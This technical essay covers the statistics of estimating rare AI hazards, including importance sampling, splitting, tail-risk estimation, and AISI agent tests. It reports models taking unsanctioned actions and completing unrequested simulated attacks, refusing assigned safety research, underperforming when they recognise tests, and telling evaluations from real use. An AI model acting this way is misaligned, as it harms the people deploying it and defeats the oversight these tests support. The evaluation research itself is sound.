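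All these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the sandbox suite's three relevant runs were the same task repeated, they also carry less information than three independent runs.

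Published results often omit the information needed for these calculations. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't tell from the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Across nine such documents from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Documents published since then may be better.

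The audit of the eight suites mainly assesses their size, using harm rates that Kaur assumed. The suites also do not all measure the same thing. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and part of XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests. A larger suite would not help if its prompts were the wrong kind. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled a sample of real user queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts may be closer than the queries are to what attackers type.

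### Whether the model has the capability

So far the unknown has been a rate. When the question is whether the model has a dangerous capability at all, the important number is the suite's sensitivity (s), the probability that it reveals the capability if the model has it. Let q be the probability of the capability before the test, and suppose for now that the suite never gives a false positive. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a null result, meaning a test that found nothing:

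P(capability | null) = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

If 30 of 100 models have the capability, a suite with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses three of them. Those three pass along with the 70 models that lack the capability, so the probability that a model that passes has it is 3/73, or about 4%. A suite with a sensitivity of 0.2 misses 24, and the probability is 24/94, or about 26%. The second suite has hardly changed the estimate from the original 30%, though it may have cost just as much to run. Running it again may not help much, because whatever hid the capability the first time will probably hide it again.

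For the gravest harms, 26% is far too high to ignore. Major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

If a model succeeded on the same weak suite, the result would be much more informative than a failure. If the suite wrongly flags 1% of models that lack the capability, then out of 100 models it would flag six that have the capability and, on average, 0.7 that do not. A flagged model therefore has a 90% chance of having the capability, compared with 30% before the test. Testers can rule out most of the remaining doubt if they can confirm the success from the logs. Even a crude test can therefore prove that a model has a capability, but a failure is evidence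 against the capability only to the extent that the test could have revealed it.

Success on a test proves only that the model can do the test task. Testers cannot safely ask a model to build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as answering questions about how to develop one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls for proxies that a model must be able to do if it can do the dangerous thing. Failure on such a proxy is good evidence that the model can't do the dangerous thing, but success may mean little, because answering questions is much easier than building a weapon. An evaluator who wants to prove the capability needs a task at least as hard as the real one, and will usually need a different task to argue that the capability is absent.

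### What determines sensitivity

The computing budget strongly affects what a test finds. On its own set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that models solved around 8% of the tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some of these tasks took as many as 50 million. With a budget below 10 million, the testers would have recorded all of these tasks as failures. AISI and the testing company Irregular also found that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones. A budget that revealed most of an older model's abilities may therefore reveal a smaller share of a newer model's.

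Tools and prompting also affect whether a test finds an ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, showing that on certain agent tasks, changing how testers elicited the model's abilities made much more difference than changing the model version. Clymer and colleagues recommend that before concluding a model can't do a task, testers do it themselves, train the model on records of how they did it, and test it again. A model that still fails probably can't do the task by that method, but it might succeed by another method or with more training examples.

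The most direct way to measure a test suite's sensitivity is to run it on positive controls, which are models already known to have the capability. If the suite caught all of 20 such models tested, the zero-event formula would put its miss rate below 13.9% and its sensitivity above 86%. A null result would then reduce a 30% prior to 6% or less. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The sensitivity estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and holds back while the reference models do not.

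Even if a test catches most unsafe models, a negative result is weak evidence of safety when the test also flags most acceptable ones. Suppose a model has a 30% probability of being unsafe, and a team of attackers can draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models. A failed attack lowers that probability to about 5% if the team succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, but only to 22% if it succeeds against 85% of them. Kaur adds that a campaign in which each attempt builds on the last counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains.

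### An early model of missed thresholds

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the sensitivity of tests varies with the severity of the danger. The model places all dangers on one scale, y, and r(y) is the rate at which tests detect danger at each level. Evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate of the system's true level. A system never passes a test above its true level, so there are no false positives.

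Suppose that policymakers set a threshold at y* and a system has reached y_t, somewhere above it. The evaluators miss the crossing only if every test between the two levels fails to detect anything. If we divide that interval into many thin slices and multiply the chances of a miss in each, we get

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to y_t

In one invented scenario, danger is scored from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With consistent testing at the lower of two detection rates, the chance of never detecting a system that reaches 10 is just under 0.1. This corresponds to a rate of 0.5 per unit of danger, since e^(−0.5 × 5) is about 0.08. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to 0.4. If the threshold is well above the level where testing drops off, the chance exceeds 0.8.

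The formula also shows that a test suite's sensitivity depends on how far the system is over the threshold. At a rate of 0.5, the evaluators would have a 92% chance of catching a system at level 10, but only about a 10% chance of catching one at 5.2, which has barely crossed the threshold. A null result is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is not far over the threshold than that it is under it. As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails those too probably has some way to go before it becomes dangerous.

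Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fall on a single scale, and real tests produce false positives. The formula also treats each test as an independent chance of detection, so it will understate the chance of a miss if a single missing tool or act of deliberate underperformance can stop every test from detecting the danger. They considered applying the model to published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, but found it hard to infer r(y) from the results and left a full case study to later work. The model is useful for seeing where a testing programme is weak, but nobody has yet measured the detection rates it would need to produce a forecast.

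## Creating the precondition on purpose and correcting for its rarity

If the precondition holds in 1% of tasks, testers who sample ordinary tasks need about 100 runs to get one that provides any information about θ. Creating the precondition deliberately, as in the running example's live suite, usually takes far less effort. The hazard will then be much more common in the test than in deployment, so the testers have to scale the result down. Survey statisticians do the same when they interview extra people from a small minority group, then give each of them less weight in the national average.

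### Deriving the weights

Divide the tasks into kinds. Let p(x) be the share of deployment tasks that are of kind x, q(x) the share of test runs that are of that kind, and h(x) the probability of the hazard on such a task. The risk per deployment task is

P(H) = Σ p(x) h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(H) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, w, which measures how common a kind of case is in deployment relative to the test. To estimate P(H), the testers score each run 1 if the hazard occurred and 0 if it did not, multiply the score by the run's weight, and average the results over all the runs.

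Suppose a hypothetical agent, unrelated to the company's three suites, also meets the precondition in 1% of its deployment tasks. Its testers carry out 200 runs, create the precondition in 100 of them, and see five hazards, all in those 100 runs.

| Kind of run | Share of deployment | Share of test | Weight | Runs | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the precondition | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 5 |
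| Without it | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 100 | 0 |

The weighted total is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and dividing it by the 200 runs gives a rate of 0.05%. The unweighted rate, 2.5%, is 50 times too high. With only two kinds of task, the calculation reduces to πθ, or 1% × 5%. Weights are more useful when there are many kinds of task, or when each run has its own weight.

The standard error of this estimate is 0.01 × √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 0.022%. A test on n ordinary tasks would have a standard error of √(0.0005 × 0.9995/n), so it would need about 10,500 tasks to match the precision of these 200 runs. Even so, five hazards in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval for θ of 1.6% to 11.3%, so the risk per task could be anywhere from 0.016% to 0.11%.

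The figure of 10,500 holds only if π is known exactly. If the testers had estimated π from ten cases in 1,000 logged tasks, the extra uncertainty would reduce the figure to below 7,000.

It also relies on the hazard being impossible without the precondition. If the testers only suspect this, their 100 clean runs without the precondition put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the hazard's rate in such tasks. Since these tasks make up 99% of deployment, the total risk could be nearly 60 times the estimate. If the testers are sure of the assumption, they should create the precondition in all 200 runs, which would double the precision. Otherwise, they need far more runs without it.

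For the company in the running example, the live suite's two hazards in 40 runs also give θ = 5%. The company should expect 0.5 damaging actions in its 1,000 tasks, with a 40% chance of at least one. The 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.6% to 17%, or 0.06 to 1.7 expected actions. Giving each of the sandbox suite's three relevant runs a weight of 10 would still produce an estimate of zero, because none of them contained a hazard.

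### Why the usual effective sample size misleads

Analysts often summarise weighted data by an effective sample size, the number of unweighted observations that would supposedly be as informative. The usual formula is

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the 200-run test, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to 392.08, so the effective sample size is 40,000/392.08, or about 102. This suggests that the test was about as informative as 102 ordinary runs, but that many ordinary runs would have had a 95% chance of finding no hazards.

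The formula uses only the weights, not the outcomes. It works well when the outcome varies about as much in every kind of run. In that case, the 100 runs with a weight of 1.98 dominate the average, and the other 100 hardly count. In this test, however, all the uncertainty comes from the runs with the precondition, and their small weight reduces both their contribution to the average and the error they add to it.

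If the five hazards had occurred in the other half of the test, the estimate would be 4.95%, with the precision of about 101 ordinary runs, so an effective sample size of 102 would be nearly right. The formula gives 102 in both cases because the weights are the same.

For rare events, it is better to report the standard error as a share of the estimate (44% in this test) and the number of hazards the estimate is based on. Testers should also check how much of the weighted total comes from the largest contribution. If one run supplies most of the total, repeating the test could give a very different estimate.

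### The test must contain every kind of case that matters

Weights can correct for a kind of case that is too common or too rare in the test, but not for one that is missing. If q(x) is zero, there are no results to weight, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. So q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x)h(x) is, which statisticians call the overlap requirement.

Suppose that the 1% of tasks with the precondition are of two kinds. In 0.8% of tasks the agent lacks a permission, and it causes a hazard 5% of the time. In the other 0.2% a tool has broken, and the agent causes a hazard 50% of the time. The true risk is 0.04% + 0.1% = 0.14%. Testers who create the precondition only by removing permissions will apply the 5% rate to the full 1% of tasks and estimate 0.05%, about a third of the true figure.

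A common check is whether the weights average 1, as they should when the test covers everything. Here they would average 0.998, because the missing kind makes up only 0.2% of deployment, even though it accounts for 71% of the risk. The check also requires someone to have listed broken tools as a separate kind. A better way to find what the test lacks is to read a sample of real tasks that met the precondition and note how each came to meet it.

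### Behaviour must be the same in test and deployment

Reweighting changes how much each kind of case counts, but it doesn't change the h(x) measured in testing. If the agent behaves differently in deployment on tasks with the same description, the weighted estimate will be wrong no matter how many runs the testers do.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated this on a much simpler system, a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music-streaming service. To estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, on new customers before knowing who would cancel, they reweighted earlier customers, whose decisions were known, to match the new customers' recorded features. They tested this method under three simulated changes and compared its average error with that of assuming the score had not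 changed.

| Simulated change | Error if the score is assumed unchanged | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the service less | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault records half the customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Recorded activity falls in all three cases. When customers really use the service less, older customers with low activity are a good guide to their behaviour, and reweighting nearly eliminates the error. When a fault has set the records to zero, many of the "inactive" customers are still listening and are unlikely to cancel. Reweighting then gives extra weight to older customers who really had lost interest, which makes the estimate worse than it would be without reweighting.

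A similar mistake is easy to make with an agent. A log entry such as "network path open" may refer to a customer's server in deployment and to a mock-up in the test. The weights look correct because the entries match, but the agent may treat the two servers differently. The weights depend only on how often each entry appears, so this difference cannot be detected from them. When a test imitates a precondition, the estimate therefore needs a further correction for how closely the imitation matches the real condition.

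Creating a real precondition can also change behaviour. Testers who need 100 impossible tasks may write them all in the same pattern, and an agent may respond differently to a task that is obviously impossible than to one that becomes impossible after an hour of work.

### Sampling rare outputs

Some preconditions are matters of luck that no tester can set up. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token at random from a list of probabilities, so a model that refuses a request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. Importance sampling handles this by drawing replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weighting each reply:

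w = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the altered model

Testers can calculate both probabilities exactly if they have access to the models' token probabilities, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by activation steering. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. Strong steering produces more harmful replies, but they can be so unlike the original model's that the weights vary widely and a few replies with huge weights determine the whole estimate. For a 100-token reply, the weight is about 0.00003 if the original model gives each token 10% less probability than the altered one, and nearly 14,000 if it gives each token 10% more.

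To keep the altered model closer to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities or used the altered model for only the first few tokens. Blending also ensures overlap, since the blended model can produce any output the original can. They chose the steering strength, blending proportions and switching point using 10% of their harmful requests, then used the same settings for all of them.

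With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 replies drawn directly from the original model. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. However, this comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful replies, so no direct count supports the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

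The method also assumes a fixed request, but small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the rewording that raised it most. An exact estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from people who ask for the same thing in different words.

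Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used importance sampling without building an altered model. They studied TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. If φ(x) is the readability score of a text x, they sampled from a "tilted" version of the model's distribution:

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

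Here λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Negative values of λ favour high scores. In the weight p(x)/p_λ(x), p(x) cancels, leaving Z(λ)e^(λφ(x)). The basic method therefore needs only the model's texts and their scores, although the team had to estimate Z(λ) from the samples.

To sample from the tilted distribution, they took an existing story, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They then accepted or rejected the new version using a rule that favours higher scores by as much as the tilt requires. They repeated this with increasingly strong tilts and combined all the results with some ordinary samples.

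They compared this with direct sampling of 4.2 million stories, giving each method about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling found few or no stories in the extreme ranges of the score. The tilted samples covered those ranges, which made it possible to estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates.

These intervals may still be too narrow, because each story is an edited version of the last and a chain can spend a long time among similar stories. When the team compared estimates from half of each chain with those from the whole, some estimates in the extremes changed by nearly their full value. They concluded that their estimates in the extremes are probably of the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with longer chains. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a story gets closer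 to the event. If the score only records whether the event happened, the tilt cannot favour stories that come closer to it.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it has, then

P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂)

Splitting divides the path to a rare event into stages and estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before. If there are three stages and each probability is 10%, the event has a probability of one in a thousand, but a sample of ordinary size is enough to estimate each 10%.

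Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that drew the longest replies. They made small random changes to these prompts, discarded any changed prompt whose reply fell below the current length threshold, and continued until they had 1,000 prompts again. Then they repeated the selection.

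For one model, Nemotron Nano 9B, the longest tenth of replies had at least 637 tokens. Prompts derived from the ones that produced those replies led to longer replies, the longest tenth of which had at least 1,267 tokens. At the next stage, 93% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a reply reaches 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.93%, based on 2,800 replies.

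Direct sampling would have worked for this model too, since 2,800 ordinary prompts should produce about 26 such replies. Splitting helps more with rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, splitting gave an estimate of 0.034% from 3,700 replies, while direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such reply. The team checked the method against direct sampling in four cases, and its average estimate fell within the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

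Eshra and colleagues describe these figures as controlled measures for comparing models, and none of them is a deployment risk. Each prompt was a sequence of 40 tokens that a formula chose from the vocabulary of a "surrogate" model. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron's estimate rose from 0.93% to 54.5% when it was its own surrogate. Estimating deployment risk from these results would require knowing how often real users send each kind of prompt, and most of what users send may be missing from the test.

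Splitting can also happen partway through a reply. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many replies at once and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. The method copies replies in groups with few replies, drops some from groups with many, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

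For example, if 100 partial replies each start with a weight of 0.01 and five of them look promising, those five have a total weight of 0.05. If the method continues 50 copies of the promising replies and 50 of the others, each promising copy has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001. If ten of the promising copies end in the rare event and none of the others do, the estimated probability of the event is 10 × 0.001 = 1%.

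Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, but the grouping determines how much the estimate varies. They tested several versions by estimating the probability of a toxic story, which was about 1.24 in 100,000. The best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far did worse than direct sampling, probably because the opening of a story is a poor guide to how it will end. Random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of repeats, yet its effective sample size was by far the highest, at 4,085 against about 750 for the others. The effective sample size must include ordinary stories, since only 0.1% of the samples were toxic enough to count.

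Their claim to beat two importance-sampling methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, is less well supported on this task. The reference probability comes from 1,048,576 direct samples and implies that 13 of them were toxic stories. With so few, the reference could easily be wrong by a quarter or more, so it can't be used to show that an average error of 1% is better than one of 10%. Single runs of the best version also varied by more than the estimate itself.

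A further experiment shows more clearly why overlap matters. The team set up each method for one threshold of toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of exceeding a lower one. The importance-sampling methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted. Their estimates were only about 40% of the reference value, while most versions of the splitting method came within about 2%. Testers should therefore be careful about reusing samples from a method tuned to an old definition of the hazard.

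### Estimating the risk without finding a bad input

Importance sampling and splitting both need to produce some examples of the hazard to estimate its probability. If a model misbehaves only in response to an input that nobody can find, both methods will usually estimate the risk as zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out a programme for estimating such risks from a model's internal workings.

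This method describes the possible inputs as a probability distribution, then calculates approximately how each layer of the network transforms it. A "catastrophe detector", also a neural network, then classifies the outputs, and the estimate is the probability that it flags an output as catastrophic. One simple version describes the activations at every layer by a multivariate normal distribution, which needs only their averages and covariances.

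In the Center's example, the detector raises an alarm only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of an alarm is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If a single cause activated all 20 features once in a million inputs, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁶.

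The Center argues that rough estimates could still be useful. A model that only pretends to be harmless would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, even if it did so too rarely for testers to see. Its probability of catastrophe should then be much higher than that of a harmless model, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two. Such an estimate requires a detector that would recognise the catastrophe, and approximations that are accurate for rare behaviour as well as typical behaviour. The Center lists the second requirement as an open problem and reports that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

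In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens that the model rarely ranks first as the next token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even with that many inputs, a token at the lowest probability occurs only about four times. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for direct sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

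Two methods used importance sampling. One treated each input position separately and sampled tokens more often if they seemed to favour the target. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that favour the target only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations. The better one split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It could then pair each first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

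Wu and Hilton compared the methods using a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This suits safety work because underestimates are usually more dangerous. Both importance-sampling methods had lower losses than the pairing method. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The method that treats positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

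In practice, the methods would probably do worse than these scores suggest. Many raw estimates were zero, where the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown risk would not have those true probabilities. The hazards were also single tokens produced in response to random text, which are far simpler than a harmful plan that an agent carries out over many steps.

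Wu and Hilton give a case in which importance sampling must fail because nobody can feasibly find the inputs it needs. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a chosen number is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that number's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. We don't yet know whether dangerous behaviour in real models has a structure that allows a similar shortcut.

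### Two results from the UK's AI Security Institute

Testers can also create preconditions for realistic agents, and AISI published two such results in 2026. Both are rates of behaviour given the precondition, so they don't estimate deployment risk until they are corrected for how often the precondition occurs in deployment.

In one set of tests, AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with internet access on and the classifiers (automated filters meant to block misuse) off. This gives θ = 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. Estimating deployment risk from this rate would require knowing how often real agents have internet access without working classifiers, and how often people give them tasks like those in the test. It would also require the rate with the classifiers on, because filters can miss things and most deployment may take place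 with them running. Finally, it would require the share of unsanctioned actions that do damage, since some may be harmless.

As an invented example for the unfiltered tasks, if 0.1% of deployment tasks match the test conditions and one unsanctioned action in ten does damage, the risk is 0.001 × 0.082 × 0.1, or about eight damaging actions per million tasks. The other 99.9% of tasks could easily contribute more if the classifiers let through even a small fraction of such actions there.

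The other result is for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off. It completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The percentages alone do not show how precise the comparison is, because they would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or 140 and 30 in 480 runs each.

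Anyone estimating the risk would again need to know how often the conditions occur and what effect the classifiers have. Because the targets were simulated, they would also need evidence that the model would treat real targets the same way and that real defences would not stop it.

The comparison does not show that Astra is 4.6 times as willing to attack, either, because completing an attack takes skill as well as an attempt. The results would look the same if both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded almost every time but Sol only about one time in five. Counting attempts and completions separately would show how much of the difference comes from skill. This matters for a forecast because real targets may be harder to attack than simulated ones.

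## Checking whether a test reproduces the precondition

The company estimates the conditional rate θ at 0.5% from its simulated suite (two damaging actions in 400 runs) and at 5% from its live suite (two in 40). The imitation network may be a poor substitute for a real one, and the company can investigate this in three steps. First, it reads the logs to confirm that the precondition held in each run. Second, it finds out whether the agent can tell the test from real use. Third, it compares the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in a sample of real cases. The logs come first because they are quick to read and because the other checks are of little use for runs in which the precondition never held.

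### Reading the run logs

A log contains the agent's instructions and tools, each step it took, and how the run was scored. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that evaluators found by reading such logs.

| Fault | Reported frequency or effect | What it can do to a hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools fail or are missing | Tool errors behind more than half of failed tasks in some evaluations | The agent never reaches the dangerous choice |
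| The scoring is wrong | Scores 16% and 17% too low on two benchmarks | Hazards go uncounted |
| The model refuses or stops engaging | No frequency given | Unwillingness looks like inability |
| The run hits a limit on time or tokens | Scores on hacking tasks still rising at 50 million tokens | The run ends before the hazard |
| The agent finds the answer online or in the files | No frequency given | A task meant to be impossible is not |
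| A successful run breaks the rules | Nearly 40% of web agents' successes in one analysis | A pass hides the harm |

These figures come from benchmarks where somebody found a problem, so they do not show how common the faults are in general. But because such faults occur, an estimator cannot rely on a clean run without checking the test.

Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. They found faults in 25 of them. In nine tasks the official answer contradicted the policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the scoring was wrong. Across 13 models, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore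 have been 1.6%, so half of the benchmark provided almost no information about what the agents could do. The team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it would have been less likely to notice a fault that made a task too easy.

Evaluators often use AI models to read logs, because reading thousands by hand is slow. On these 50 tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35 as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the team identified in its manual check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Such models can reduce how much people need to read, but their counts of faulty tasks were 32% to 40% too high. These figures may also understate how many faulty tasks the models miss, because the team did its manual check after seeing a first set of AI labels. Human reviewers disagree too, and a separate team at Amazon reached the same verdict as the first team on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

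The accuracy a judge needs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for a rare event, such as a deleted database, should worry mainly about misses, because people can check the few alarms by hand. Someone counting the runs in which the precondition held must also worry about false alarms, because that count is the denominator of θ. The judge also needs the whole log, including the agent's instructions, and someone should compare its labels with human labels on runs that were not used to write the labelling rules.

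For each live run, the company needs to check whether the agent could actually reach an outside system and whether it could have finished the task by permitted means. Suppose that in ten of the 40 runs the agent found a permitted route the testers had overlooked, and that none of those ten involved a hazard. Those runs would not count, and the estimate of θ would rise from 2/40, or 5%, to 2/30, or 6.7%. Assume instead that the logs confirm the original counts, so the estimate stays at 5%.

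### Whether the model can tell the test from real use

Evaluators measure evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often the model says, without prompting, that it may be under test, or by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones.

AISI used both measures in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026), which tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The team used Petri, an open-source tool in which a second AI model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. The invented results were often implausible, so the team gave Petri a system prompt and tools modelled on those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

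A model can recognise a test from its environment, such as a fake-looking file listing, or from its task, if people rarely request it outside a test. Souly and colleagues compared three sets of transcripts to separate these two effects.

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks re-created in the modified Petri | Ordinary | Simulated |
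| Sabotage scenarios in the modified Petri | Sensitive research | Simulated |

The staff transcripts and their re-creations share the same tasks, so a model that can tell them apart must be reacting to the environment. The team showed models one of each and asked which came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. (Accuracy far below 50% would be no more reassuring than accuracy far above it, since a model that reliably picks the wrong transcript can still tell the two apart.)

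The sabotage scenarios were much less convincing. Every model in the comparison rated them as more test-like than the real transcripts, often citing how unusually sensitive or high-stakes the situations were. The models could still recognise the test from the task, even though the environment had become hard to recognise as a test.

The team did not confirm sabotage by any model. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research, and an open refusal does not show what a model would do covertly if it accepted the task. The real transcripts also came only from one organisation's use of Sonnet 4.5, and the comparisons did not include GPT-5.

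The amount of suspicion evaluators report also depends on which versions of a conversation they count. Petri can rewind a conversation and try a different approach if the tested model becomes suspicious. Souly and colleagues generally found less suspicion in the final versions than across all versions, so a report that covered only the final versions would make the test look more convincing than it was.

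Newer models seem harder to fool. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports two attempts to make Petri more realistic. In "critique refinement", Petri drafts several versions of its next move. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, Petri revises it, and the copy chooses whichever version looks more like real use. The main experiments put each of four drafts through two rounds of this, then picked one by knockout. The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its messages so that Petri can supply the replies.

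Their main measure was the "realism win rate". The tested model compares a test transcript with a real one, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it judges the test to be more realistic. A perfect imitation would score about 50%.

| Model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

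On a smaller set of coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but it added no more than about three percentage points for any of the other four models. Combining both methods gave the highest rate for every model.

Most of these scenarios were unusual enough for the task alone to arouse suspicion. To remove that effect, the team started tests from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each re-creation with the original. With either method alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, meaning that they picked out the re-creation more than four times in five. In the AISI case study, older models performed close to chance on a similar comparison. The two studies used different prompts and simulators, so the difference may not be due entirely to better models, but evaluators can't safely assume that a near-chance result for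 one model will hold for the next.

### Unspoken suspicion

Critique refinement was much better at removing models' suspicious remarks than at getting them to judge the tests realistic. With 11 rounds of criticism, a score for how strongly Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion fell from 19% of its maximum to under 1%. When asked directly to compare tests with real transcripts, the same model still judged the test less realistic in 89% of pairs.

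Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested as a lower bound on evaluation awareness. They regard its answers to a direct question as probably closer to an upper bound, because the question may lead the model to notice things it would not otherwise have considered.

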